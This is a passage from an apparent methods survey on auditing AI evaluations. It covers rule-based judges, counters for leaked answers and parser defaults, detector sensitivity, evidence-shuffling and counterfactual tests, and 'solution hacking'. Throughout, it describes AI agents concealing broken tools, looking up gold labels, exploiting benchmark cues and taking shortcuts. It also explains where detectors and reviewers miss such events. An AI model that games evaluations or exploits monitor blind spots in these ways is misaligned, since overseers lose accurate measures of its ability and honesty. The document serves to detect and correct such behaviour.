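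Much of the gain on Deceivers may come from the rules rather than the solver. Deceivers includes agents whose tools were deliberately broken, and it labels such an agent deceptive if it then gave a substantive answer without admitting the problem. FormalJudge's first rule is almost identical, since it checks whether a tool had an error, the answer was substantive and the agent disclosed no problem. The plain judge had to decide whether the agent was honest without this definition. The facts also have fixed values by the time the solver runs, so a line of ordinary code could apply the rule just as well.

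A fairer comparison would give a language model the same facts and rules and let it decide the verdict. The paper's appendix describes a similar baseline, with four extracted facts and no solver, but the main table doesn't include it. On the other two benchmarks, the gold labels come from language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge, so accuracy there measures agreement with models rather than with people. The VitaBench version also includes a language model as an "aggregator", which can bypass the facts again if it makes the final decision.

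*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and restricts which facts a model may supply. It lists the permitted facts separately from the conclusions of the rules. In the tenancy example, the model could supply "the tenant returned the keys" as a premise, but the system would reject "the tenant wins", so that verdict could come only from applying a rule. The full system also has the model read the case twice and gives no answer if the two results disagree. On some tasks, a language model also checks the facts against the source.

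They tested it on 240 legal questions that take two to four steps, some with a missing link, so that the conclusion doesn't follow. A model reasoning in ordinary language got 84.6% right overall but only 69.2% of those with a missing link. The best baseline without a solver, which also retrieved the relevant rules, got 87.9% overall. Adding a solver to a single reading raised this to 98.8%. The full system got 97.1%, counting unanswered questions as errors, which is not significantly different from the solver alone. (In these runs the restriction on facts was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested the enforced version later on recorded proposals.)

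So the solver accounts for most of the improvement, while the other controls mainly withhold doubtful answers. On ContractNLI, a test of judging what follows from a contract, checking the source withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that remained after two readings by DeepSeek, along with 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

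A solver also can't correct a poor reading of the case. When DeepSeek or Qwen2.5-72B read the legal questions, the full system scored 7.9 points below the same model's best result without the system. Each model tended to make the same mistake in both readings, so checking whether the readings agree doesn't catch it.

### Facts chosen to fit the verdict

Code can ensure that a verdict follows from the recorded facts, but not that the model settled those facts before choosing a verdict. A model that already favours the landlord can record the keys as not returned, and the code will compute "landlord". This verdict matches the recorded facts and would change if someone edited them, so it passes both tests that Somov and colleagues used. The facts section of a court decision can likewise be written to fit a verdict already reached.

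Some facts leave more room for this than others. Anyone can check the date on a receipt for the keys, but whether a stain goes beyond fair wear and tear is a matter of opinion. Evaluators should therefore compare the fields, particularly those that require an opinion, with labels from people who don't know the verdict. Asking about each fact separately also makes it harder for a model to fit the facts together. FormalJudge does this and often supplies only the relevant part of the record, although six of its 15 questions for Deceivers come with the full record.

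A field can also restate the verdict under another name. Under one of FormalJudge's rules, an agent is deceptive if it disclosed a problem, gave a substantive answer and fabricated content after the disclosure. FormalJudge establishes the third fact by asking the model whether the agent fabricated anything after admitting problems, which is nearly the same as asking whether it was deceptive. CPUNeSy's restriction would exclude "the tenant wins" but allow "the landlord wrongly kept the deposit" if that were on the list of permitted facts.

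A field that already decides the case will usually predict the verdict on its own, but so can a field that records a genuine fact, such as unreturned keys when their return is required. A more useful test is whether a person could fill in the field without first deciding the case. If not, the designer can replace it with narrower observations, such as whether each figure in the agent's answer appears in the file it read. This isn't always possible. In a dispute about a stained carpet, the parties may disagree about whether the stain is fair wear and tear, and someone still has to judge that.

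## Audit counters: what they record and what a zero means

The harness can log some shortcuts as they happen, such as a parser entering "landlord" for a reply it can't read, or a tool returning the answer file. An audit counter is a logged count of how often a defined forbidden event occurred in a run, together with the number of opportunities for it. A report of "no leaks in 200 runs, using a detector that caught 35 of 50 planted ones" is easier to interpret than a bare statement that nobody observed any leakage, because readers can use the numbers to estimate a limit on how many leaks went unnoticed.

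### Specifying a counter

To specify a counter, an evaluator has to state the event it counts, where in the harness it is logged, the denominator, the detector that recognises the event, and the detector's sensitivity (the share of real events it catches).

Suppose the tenancy benchmark's case files no longer contain the rulings, and the system now has a search tool and two models. The first model recommends a verdict. The second, which is the one being evaluated, reads the file and the recommendation and decides. The table defines a counter for each route and gives its count after one run through the 200 disputes.

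| | Stated verdict taken over | Gold label read before scoring | Answer produced by a schema default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The harness scores a verdict that the deciding model did not write | A tool returns the ruling in the case before the model submits its verdict | The parser enters a verdict that it did not find in the reply |
| Where logged | Where the harness stores the verdict, with the name of the source field | At the tool layer, with the time | At the line of code that enters the default |
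| Denominator | 200 verdicts | 200 runs | 200 replies |
| Detector | Compares the source field with the permitted one | Searches everything a tool returns for the case number | The line of code itself |
| Sensitivity | Close to 100% | 70% (35 of 50 planted rulings) | Close to 100% |
| Count | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The parser entered "landlord" in all six defaults. The landlord had won four of those disputes, so the defaults added two points to the score. The counter records only defaults, so it would not record a clear verdict that the parser misread, as when one parser read "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT".

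The counter for stated verdicts detects when the harness copies the recommendation into the verdict field, but not when the deciding model repeats a recommendation from its prompt. The log looks the same whether the model copied the recommendation or reached the same verdict from the lease. For copying by the model, the harness can count only the prompts that contain a recommendation, which here is all 200.

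The gold-label counter must record the time of each event because the scorer has to open the answer file for every case. Without times, a reader of the log couldn't distinguish an improper read from the 200 legitimate ones.

### Measured, not measured and not reported

A zero in a log can mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that the necessary data never arrived. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that audited the agent leaderboard, studied whether notes saved from an AI agent's past web browsing help a model answer later questions. They drew this distinction when recording the resources used to make each kind of note. Saving a page unchanged takes no calls to a language model, so the number of calls is a measured zero. With no call, there are no call properties to measure, so they exclude the case from the denominator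 for those measurements. Some services don't disclose a figure, and the true figure may be large.

The same distinction applies to leaks. If the detector searched the results of all 200 tenancy runs and found no ruling, the zero is measured. If the logs of 40 runs are lost, those runs are not measured, and the count is zero out of 160. If the search service returns a summary without listing the pages it read, the number of rulings among those pages is not reported. Entering 0 in all three situations would make the runs without data look free of leaks.

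Yang and colleagues kept such cases separate in their leakage audit, which checks whether a saved note contains the answer to a later question. They did this instead of counting the cases as clean. Only a language model can grade answers to 156 of their benchmark's 451 questions, so the audit records those questions as undecidable. It also excludes 69 multiple-choice questions from its overall rates because their answers, at one to five characters, are too short for a text search to be useful.

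In a side experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the harness at first recorded a reward of zero whenever a test suite crashed without printing a result. After the correction, 37 such readings count as unscorable instead of failed.

### How many events a zero rules out

Suppose k forbidden events occurred in a run and the detector catches each one independently with probability s. The chance that it counts none is:

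P(count = 0) = (1 − s)^k

| Events that occurred | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

By the usual 95% standard, a zero rules out any number of events that the detector would miss entirely less than 5% of the time. At a sensitivity of 0.7, that rules out three or more events but not two. The system may therefore have read up to two rulings in the tenancy run without being detected. Those rulings could have added at most one point to the score, an error small enough for most purposes.

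The sensitivity is itself an estimate. Catching 35 of 50 planted rulings is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 0.56 to 0.81. At 0.56, a count of zero rules out four or more events, but there could still have been one to three.

Predicting future runs is a different problem. If the event occurs in a share p of runs, a perfect detector finds none in n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

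p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of runs, so for 500 runs it is 0.6%. An imperfect detector counts only a share s of the events, called its sensitivity, which raises the bound to 3/(ns). With 200 runs and a sensitivity of 0.7, the bound is about 2.1%. By the calculation above, the tenancy system read at most two rulings in this run, but it might read four in the next 200 disputes.

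Both calculations require independent trials. An agent that makes 20 searches per case has made 500 searches after 25 cases, but if it looks for the answer key in one search, it will probably do so in the next. If all the searches in a case behave alike, there are effectively 25 trials, and the bound rises from 0.6% to 11%. The gold-label counter therefore uses runs, not search results, as its denominator.

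### A detector that misses a whole channel

The sensitivity of 0.7 in the tenancy example is an average and can be badly misleading. Suppose the evaluator had planted 35 of the 50 rulings in files on the disk and 15 on web pages. The detector searches for case numbers, which the files contain, but the tribunal's website lists disputes by the parties' names. The detector would have caught all 35 files and none of the 15 pages.

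The detector's sensitivity is then 1 for files and 0 for the web. If the system read 40 rulings on the tribunal's website, the chance of counting none is (1 − 0)^40, which is 1. The bound for future runs fails for the same reason. Five hundred runs without a detection show that the system rarely reads rulings from the disk, but they don't show how often it reads them online. More runs don't help, because the detector misses every web read. The evaluator needs a separate counter for each channel, with its own planted test, and should report a channel without a working detector as not measured.

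The audit by Yang and colleagues has a blind spot of this kind. Before searching a saved page for an answer, their detector deletes punctuation without replacing it with a space. So status="paid" becomes "statuspaid", and the detector doesn't find the answer "paid". Their text versions of web pages are full of quotation marks and equals signs, so Yang and colleagues describe all their leakage rates as lower bounds.

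### Planted controls and transcript reviewers

Yang and colleagues knew about this fault because they test the detector against 17 controls. Some are planted leaks it must catch, others are clean texts it must not flag, and two are leaks it is known to miss. Keeping those two in the test means somebody will notice if a later version of the matching software fixes the fault. If any control gives an unexpected result, the audit stops.

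This is good practice, and it rules out the worst failure, a detector that never fires, but it doesn't estimate sensitivity. The 17 controls include two known misses and at least two clean texts, so at most 13 are leaks that the detector must catch. Even if those 13 were a random sample of real leaks, catching all of them would exclude only a sensitivity below 79%, since 0.79^13 is about 0.05. They aren't a random sample, because someone had to think of them, and people tend to plant leaks they already know how to detect.

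Transcript reviewers, whether people or language models, can recognise forms of cheating that no text search would find. But when people check only the transcripts a model has flagged, as in CAISI's review of its old logs, they remove false alarms from the count without finding the cases the model missed. The keyword search that Gupta and colleagues ran on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could also have missed cases. Nobody measured its sensitivity, s, so its count of zero puts no upper limit on how many.

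Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems to. If three reviewers each miss 30% of the leaks independently, all three miss only 2.7%. But reviewers tend to miss the same things, as Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, found with panels of three small language models that judged claims without looking anything up. One false claim moved the release of the film *Pacific Rim* from 12 to 14 July 2013, and all three models accepted it. Zhou and Lin measured the overlap with a ratio they call lift:

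L = q / (p₁ · p₂ · p₃)

Here q is the share of false claims that all three models accept, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares that each model accepts individually. If the models erred independently, L would be about 1. For 214 claims with altered numbers, all of which a stronger model had recognised as false, q was 15.9% and L was 3.1. For 286 claims with swapped names, q was 3.1%, but L was 18.

Some of this overlap probably reflects claims that are hard for everyone, and judging claims is not the same as reviewing transcripts. But if three transcript reviewers overlapped as much as the panel did on numbers, they would jointly miss about 8% of the leaks instead of 2.7%. Evaluators should therefore plant leaks and measure the sensitivity of the whole panel, because multiplying the individual miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate.

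### Leaked search results in OracleProto

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models forecast events whose outcomes are already known. Twenty-seven configurations of 15 models each answered 300 questions three times, giving 24,300 predictions. To prevent hindsight, the study used models released before the events and limited web searches to pages dated no later than the day before the outcome. Because page dates are unreliable, another language model then removed any search result that mentioned something after the cut-off. This filter never saw the question or its answer, so it couldn't favour results that supported the right forecast.

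They then drew 10,000 of the remaining results at random and had GPT 6.1 Sol look for facts from after the cut-off. It flagged 137 (1.37%). People confirmed all 137 as leaks and found none among 1,000 of the unflagged results.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't prove that GPT 6.1 Sol missed nothing, but it limits how many leaks the model is likely to have missed. If 28 of the 9,863 unflagged results were leaks, a random sample of 1,000 would have a slightly less than 5% chance of containing none. At 95% confidence, the model could therefore have missed up to 27 leaks, which would bring the total to 164 (1.64%) and lower its sensitivity to 84%. This assumes that the human reviewers overlooked nothing. Few leakage audits allow this calculation, because few check a sample of the results their detector didn't flag.

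The 1.37% looks more reassuring than it is because it is a share of search results, while the benchmark scores predictions, each of which draws on several results. According to the paper's counts for four of the models, an average of about seven results per prediction passed the filter. If leaks fell on results at random, the results for about 9% of predictions would have included at least one leak. The true share is lower if leaks cluster in a few questions. A leaked result also may not contain the answer, since the audit counted any fact from after the cut-off, including facts about unrelated events.

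Ma and colleagues also reran four models on a fixed store of search results, with and without the filter. With only the date limit, the models scored between 12.7 and 16.4 points higher out of 100. The best and worst of the 27 configurations were only 11 points apart, so an evaluation that relied on page dates could easily produce a meaningless ranking. Not all of the increase is due to leakage, because the filter also removed legitimate results. It removed almost 60% of all results, including schedules and predictions of later events, and in one case it treated a page from September 2025 as later than a cut-off in April 2026. The audit can't count wrongly removed results because it covered only those the filter had kept.

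A counter can also miss a leak because of how it defines the event. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so pages from 7 June were allowed, and a race report from that day named all three. GPT-5.3 Codex, on a low reasoning setting, searched for the result, retrieved the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. On its default setting, it didn't search and got all three drivers wrong each time. The report gave away the answer, but the filter and the audit were both right to pass it because it contained nothing from after the cut-off.

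A second counter, for results that state the answer, would have caught this. It needs the gold label, so using it as a filter might delete legitimate evidence just for pointing to the right answer. Counting after the run avoids this because it can't affect what the model sees. Yang and colleagues likewise counted the saved notes that contained an answer without removing them.

### Gold labels in place of missing verdicts

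A harness can also give a system credit by filling a gap in its output with the gold label. Zhou and Lin state that they never did this. In part of their study, the three judges received a trusted reference text with each claim, and any missing verdicts stayed missing. The statement is a declaration about their software and not a logged count, but the counts they give support it. Each of their two main sets of claims required 1,800 verdicts, three for each of 600 claims, and the final record contains 1,800 readable ones. A fallback for missing verdicts would have had nothing to fill in. (The count comes after retries, so it includes verdicts from replies that were unreadable at first.)

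Another part of Zhou and Lin's study had used gold labels. It tested a policy that gave judges a reference for every claim, using claims that contradicted themselves. An earlier simulation assumed that judges with a reference always reach the right verdict, so it reported that they accepted no false claims. When Zhou and Lin ran the actual judges, a majority accepted 42 of the 300 false claims (14%), compared with about 1% when the same judges had no references. The simulation had therefore hidden a case in which extra evidence made the judges worse. A reference apparently doesn't help a judge notice that a claim contradicts itself, and may even distract from the contradiction.

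A fixed default can do similar damage if the unreadable replies have something in common. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model describe requests to a chatbot by filling in fixed fields, such as the topic and whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. Fixed rules then determined which of two responses to each request was better, and another model was trained on the results. On a test set of 200 requests, the first model filled in the fields in the correct format for 192. For the other eight, it declined the task or wrote a supportive message to the user.

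The overall failure rate was 4%, but all eight failures were among the 22 requests labelled as harmful and about self-harm, where the rate was 36%. Lyu and Rahmani recorded them as failures instead of entering default values. If the parser had entered "benign" as the topic, their rules would have classed a refusal of such a request as unjustified and a substantive answer as helpful. The training data would then have rewarded the model for helping people harm themselves. A counter for defaults should therefore report where they occurred as well as how many there were.

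Lyu and Rahmani also stored every field value and the rule that produced each verdict, so they could recompute all 465 preferences in their training data and the reason for leaving out 16 other pairs. These records are much stronger than a count because a reader can trace any verdict back to its source. They don't show that the field values were right, however. Judged against the majority view of six human raters, the model's record of whether there was a request for step-by-step instructions was wrong in 43 of 182 cases.

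### Scoring the flagged cases

When a counter isn't zero, the evaluator has to decide how to score the affected cases. Suppose a new version of the tenancy system gets 150 of the 200 disputes right. The gold-label counter flags ten of its runs, nine of which gave the correct verdict. The evaluator blocks the tribunal's website and reruns the ten cases, and the system gets seven right.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
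|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 150 / 200 | 75.0% |
| Drop the flagged cases | 141 / 190 | 74.2% |
| Block the route and use the rerun | 148 / 200 | 74.0% |
| Count the flagged cases as wrong | 141 / 200 | 70.5% |

Counting flagged cases as wrong suits a competition whose rules forbid looking up answers, because it removes any reward for doing so. It usually underestimates ability, since the system would have decided some of those cases correctly by itself. Dropping flagged cases assumes that they are as hard as the rest, which may not be true if systems look up answers mainly in difficult cases.

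A rerun gives the best estimate of ability, provided that the block covers every copy of the answer. Some reviewers examine only successful attempts, because failed ones earn no points, so rerunning the flagged cases can only lower the score. A system with a true accuracy of 75% would fail two or three of ten such cases on the rerun even if the lookups had never helped it. Reviewers should therefore flag failed attempts as well. Whichever rule they choose, they should apply it to every system and setting. Anthropic did not do this in its BrowseComp corrections.

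Some lookups also go undetected. If the sensitivity is 0.7 and ten lookups are detected, there were probably about 14, so about four are among the cases that look clean. If the system got all four right and would have got them wrong without the lookup, the strictest score in the table falls from 70.5% to 68.5%. The same correction applies to real counts. If the judge that Wang and colleagues used caught 83% of the leaked answers on MedQA, as it did in their check against human labels, then there were about 41 leaked answers, of which it found 34.

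Unreadable and missing replies also need a scoring rule, and the right one depends on what caused them. Ma and colleagues give no credit for refusals and invalid answers, but treat a prediction lost to a technical fault as missing, and publish no official score for a configuration until it is complete. Yang and colleagues rerun replies that were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have made the saved notes look harmful, when the failure came from a length limit.

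It is best to fix all these rules before the run. Ma and colleagues knew that the answer to the Monaco question had leaked, but they kept the question in their benchmark and reported the case separately, because removing questions after seeing the models' answers would change what the score measures. An evaluator who chooses a rule after the run can pick the one that gives the result they want. For example, a rival system that scored 73% with no flagged cases would rank below the tenancy system under three of the rules in the table and above it under the strictest one. If nobody chose a rule in advance, the evaluator should publish both results and claim no winner.

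## Testing whether the evidence drives the verdict

In its latest run, the tenancy system is right in 156 of the 200 disputes, and its counters for stated verdicts, gold-label reads and schema defaults all read zero. It is tempting to conclude that the system reasoned its way to those 156 verdicts. That conclusion needs three premises:

- Complete list: the counters cover every route by which a verdict can reach the system or the answer format can earn it points.
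- Working detectors: a count of zero means that no such event occurred.
- Nothing but reasoning: a correct verdict that came by none of the listed routes came from reasoning about the case.

The evaluator can test the detectors by planting events. It is harder to show that the detectors cover every route, because the evaluator can't plant an event on a route they haven't thought of.

Even if the list is complete and the detectors are perfect, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose 120 tenants attached photographs and 96 of them won, while 60 of the 80 tenants without photographs lost. A system that finds for the tenant only when the file contains a photograph, whatever the photograph shows, is right in 96 + 60 = 156 of the 200 disputes. All the counters correctly read zero, because the system copied no ruling, opened no answer file and always gave a readable verdict.

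Adding a counter for photographs wouldn't fix the argument, because a system can also reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. It might misread the notice clause in a lease and rule for the landlord, who should have won for a different reason, which is that the tenant had kept the keys. Such a mistake isn't a shortcut, but when there are only two possible verdicts, it will often lead to the right one.

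A counter records what happened during a run, but an evaluator needs an intervention test to find out whether different facts would have changed the verdict. Masked controls change words that give the answer away, and edits to intermediate fields change the system's own findings. The evaluator can also change the evidence itself. If a photograph of a clean carpet is replaced with one of a large burn, the verdict should change to favor the landlord, but the system that only checks for photographs will still find for the tenant.

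### Giving each case another case's evidence

The cheapest change to the evidence needs no rewriting, because the evaluator can simply swap the evidence between cases. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, combines this with a check on how far simple descriptive features predict the labels. The two measures are the Metadata Prior Dominance Score (MPDS) and ΔEvi:

MPDS = Acc(metadata) / Acc(full)

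ΔEvi = Acc(full) − Acc(shuffled)

Acc(full) is the system's ordinary accuracy. Acc(metadata) is the accuracy of a rule that sees only features such as the type of question or the form of the answer, and gives the most common label for items with those features. Acc(shuffled) is the system's accuracy when each item keeps its question and gold label but gets another item's evidence. Shao averages this accuracy over eight shuffles. If ΔEvi is near zero, the system's accuracy barely depended on which evidence it received.

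The two measures can disagree. Shao built a synthetic version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, on which the MPDS was 0.643 and ΔEvi was zero. That MPDS looks fairly reassuring, because it means the metadata rule was right only about two-thirds as often as the full system. Shao designed this case as a counterexample, and it proves that the MPDS can be moderate even when the evidence has no effect on the verdict. It does not show that this is common, and Shao found no natural benchmark like it.

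The ratio is also hard to interpret because it is 1 whether the rule and the system are both right half the time or both right 80% of the time. Subtracting the accuracy of always giving the most common label from its numerator and denominator lowers the synthetic HotpotQA figure from 0.643 to 0.03. The two figures imply that the full system was right about 1.6 times as often as it would have been by always giving the most common label. Since the evidence made no difference, that advantage must have come from what the shuffle left in place, mainly the question.

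Shao then measured ΔEvi on three other datasets, first with a simple classifier based on word counts and then with BERT and related language models, which are stronger. FEVER is a set of claims to check against evidence.

| Dataset | ΔEvi, word counts | ΔEvi, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, reconstructed | about 0 | 0.002 or less |

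On SNLI, shuffling the premises didn't lower the word-count classifier's accuracy, but it lowered BERT's by 37 points. The classifier's ΔEvi was zero because a model that adds up word weights can hardly compare two sentences, not because the labels are independent of the premises. Judging a benchmark therefore requires a stronger model, but a ΔEvi of zero is enough to show that a particular system's accuracy didn't depend on the evidence.

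In the reconstructed HotpotQA, 578 of the 600 test items have the same label. A model that always gives that label is right 96% of the time, with or without the evidence, so the near-zero results do little to show whether the labels depend on the evidence.

A high ΔEvi is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. When Shao shuffled the FEVER evidence, one model abstained on at least 1,980 of the 2,000 items every time. Abstaining is sensible when the evidence is about something else, so the large fall in accuracy shows that the model noticed the mismatch, but not how well it weighs relevant evidence.

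The rule about photographs would also get a high ΔEvi, although the system never uses what a photograph shows. Tenants won 116 of the 200 disputes (58%), and 60% of the files contain photographs. With the files shuffled, the rule would be right in about 0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 42%, or 52%, of disputes, which gives a ΔEvi of 26 points. The MPDS would expose this rule only if someone had listed the presence of photographs among the metadata. Shao acknowledges that the method tests sensitivity to which evidence is present, not the quality of the reasoning.

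### Different policies, identical answers

A more precise test changes one fact and leaves the rest of the case alone. An evaluator needs at least two such changes, one that should reverse the verdict and one that shouldn't. In the table, the tenant should win the original dispute. The decisive change is that the tenant did not return the keys, and the irrelevant change is the colour of the front door.

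| Policy | Original | Decisive change | Irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the facts | Tenant | Landlord | Tenant |
| Never changes its verdict | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Reverses its verdict after any change | Tenant | Landlord | Landlord |

A system that follows the facts and one that never changes its verdict when a dispute is edited give identical answers on the original disputes, so testing 10,000 of them instead of 200 wouldn't help. The decisive change distinguishes the two, because only the first system changes its verdict. The irrelevant change distinguishes that system from one that reacts to any edit.

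Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, turned this into an audit an evaluator can carry out before running any model. The evaluator lists the policies a system might follow and the answers the test will collect. The test identifies a property, such as following the facts, only if every policy with the property differs in at least one answer from every policy without it.

They applied the audit to short logical puzzles in which a statement is true, false or unknown. They considered one ideal policy and six faulty ones, and all seven gave the same answers to the original puzzles. After they added a decisive change, three faulty policies still matched the ideal one, and after they added an irrelevant change, two did. The evaluators could also obtain each answer either by letting the model write it or by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Using both methods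 left one faulty policy, which worked only for some assignments of the letters A, B and C to the answers. Trying all six assignments exposed it.

The full test has 36 combinations of puzzle version, letter assignment and way of obtaining the answer, but two well-chosen combinations are enough to separate the ideal policy from the other six. This depends on the list of policies, just as the argument from clean counters depends on the list of routes. An eighth policy could pass without following the logic, for instance by responding to the length and wording of the edited texts, which differed because the decisive changes replaced a statement while the irrelevant ones added one.

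Luo and colleagues also tested two real models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In their main comparison, the models got 62.0% of the original puzzles right, but they also gave the right answer after the decisive change and kept their answer after the irrelevant one in only 32.4% of cases. Much of that gap arises because the second figure requires a model to be right more than once. A model that was right on 62% of the originals and, independently, on 62% of the changed versions would get both right only 38% of the time.

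A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that the models often stuck to their answers. In the 232 cases where they got the original question right, they kept that answer after 91.8% of the irrelevant changes but gave the right new answer after only 16.8% of the decisive ones. But every decisive change in this experiment made the right answer "unknown", so a general reluctance to say "unknown" would produce the same result.

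### Regular features that point to the evidence

A system can base its answers on the right evidence and still rely on a peculiarity of the benchmark to find it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, studied this in harness optimisation, where a coding model repeatedly rewrites the harness around a fixed language model to raise its score. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark doesn't expose the problem, because they share the same peculiarities.

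Syn-Ledger is a set of 320 arithmetic tasks about invented accounts. Each task comes with twelve documents, two of which contain the amounts needed. The correct answer never appears as a number in the input, and the scorer accepts only the correct whole number. Counters for stated answers and schema defaults would therefore have nothing to record.

The documents nevertheless have features that help identify which ones contain the evidence. Documents with the needed amounts are more likely than the others to have a short file name, sit in a shallow folder, appear early in broad search results, show their key records in the first half and use a standard table format. In the original version, seven-eighths of the evidence documents have each feature, compared with half of the others. In a neutralised version, each feature is equally common in both groups, while the questions, records and correct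 answers stay the same.

The table shows accuracy on 208 tasks not used in the optimisation. HarnessEvolve is an existing optimisation method. Zhu and colleagues developed CHASE, which uses a second model to search for changes in presentation that destroy the harness's gain. Later versions of the harness must keep their gain under those changes.

| Harness | Original | Neutralised | Gain on original (points) | Gain on neutralised (points) |
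|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 81.89% | 15.22% | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 11.70 | 3.04 |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | 5.29 | 23.08 |

The harness optimised with HarnessEvolve lost 75 points on the neutralised version, but the optimisation explains only about 9 of them. The unoptimised harness lost 67 points, so the agent already depended on the features before optimisation. Most of the gain from optimisation disappeared, and the remaining 3 points of gain could be due to chance.

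Neutralising the features also made the tasks harder for an honest agent. The agent may open files only six times per task, and each opening shows three of a document's six records, so reading all twelve documents would take 24 openings. Some of the fall therefore comes from losing useful cues about where to look. Following such cues is reasonable when they reliably lead to the important records. Zhu and colleagues sensibly separate legitimate cues from shortcuts by asking whether solving the task requires the feature and whether the system can count on it in actual use.

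Shuffling the evidence would not have revealed this dependence, because an intervention tests only whether the system depends on what the evaluator changed. Replacing either of the two evidence documents changes the correct answer, so an agent that scored 94% with the right documents would do much worse with documents from another task.

Syn-Ledger also has five placebo changes, such as different line endings, extra spaces and new section labels, that are unrelated to where the evidence is. Zhu and colleagues used them only to check that the correct answers stayed the same. It would be useful to run the harnesses on these versions too, to see how much the scores move when nothing relevant has changed.

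The result on a real benchmark was harder to explain. On 49 OfficeQA questions about US Treasury documents, an optimised harness initially scored 8.16 points above the unoptimised one. When Zhu and colleagues put the text of the search results in a differently named field, it scored 5.10 points below. The gain evidently depended on the format of the search results, though the reason is still unclear. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the harness relied on the usual position of units and notes near a table, but the new format didn't move them, and a further test that did move them made no additional difference to the score.

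On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, changing the format cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 points. With 21 tasks and five attempts at each, that drop equals five attempts out of 105. The optimised harness succeeded four fewer times, and the unoptimised one succeeded one more time. This difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### Grading the method

An evaluator can read how the system reached its answer instead of changing the case. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics, physics and chemistry problems in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They use the term "solution hacking" for reaching the right answer by guessing, searching or extending a pattern at the step where the problem calls for a derivation.

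Under their definition, a method counts as a hack only if it replaces an essential step that the problem is meant to test, bypasses the ability in question and fails to establish the answer independently. A system can therefore use a different method from the reference solution. For example, trying possible roots of an equation is legitimate if trial is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. It isn't legitimate to recall a likely answer and confirm that it fits one condition, because other answers might fit too.

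A panel of language models flagged as hacks 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones, although the definition of a hack covers only right answers. The share of hacks among correct answers better measures how far they inflate a score. On the competition and exam problems together, this share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

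Subject experts had labelled 293 of the solutions used to check the panel. The panel missed 39% of the hacks they identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but that doesn't follow. If p is the true share of hacks, the panel will flag a share

q = 0.61·p + 0.17·(1 − p)

The two kinds of error cancel when p is about 30%. The panel reports too few hacks when p is higher and too many when it is lower. The panel's 37.4% would correspond to a true rate of about 46%, and its 28.3% to about 26%. This correction is rough because the error rates clearly vary. The panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, so it can't have wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones there. Each expert label also came from one person, so it is unclear how often experts would disagree.

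One of the paper's examples shows how a grader can mistake an unusual method for an unsound one. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, then tested nearby numbers until it found six consecutive primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack, partly because the model showed only that its candidate matched the product. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so matching the product proves the answer. The search might still bypass the skill that the problem's author wanted to test.

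Ren and colleagues also told three models not to use shortcuts and let them decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of problems, the share of solutions flagged as hacks fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers both correct and clean fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. They infer that the lost points had mostly come from shortcuts, which is plausible, but letting models decline also loses some legitimate solutions. In physics, the share of correct and clean answers fell from 26.7% to 20.9% when the models had to set out a plan first. On competition mathematics, another version of the instructions raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models could do the proper derivation when told to.

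### Grading the reasons for a verdict

Judgments about rules and facts allow a more specific check, because a grader can list the grounds that a decision needs. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the right decision is to reject a claim. One response overlooks a valid waiver of a deadline and rejects the claim because the claimant missed that deadline. Another recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the loss isn't covered. A grader who checks only the verdict would give both the same mark.

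Their benchmark covers policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. A language model extracts the claims made in a response's reasoning, and fixed checks compare them with the rules, conditions and evidence that the decision requires. An average of 40.2% of the correct decisions by six open-weight models had incomplete grounds, with rates ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst.

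Reasoning can justify a verdict without covering every required ground. In the example with three criteria for returning the deposit, unreturned keys alone justify a verdict for the landlord, but a grader that requires a finding on every criterion would mark that reasoning as incomplete. Zhao and colleagues state that they measure whether the required grounds are present, not just whether the stated reasoning is sufficient.

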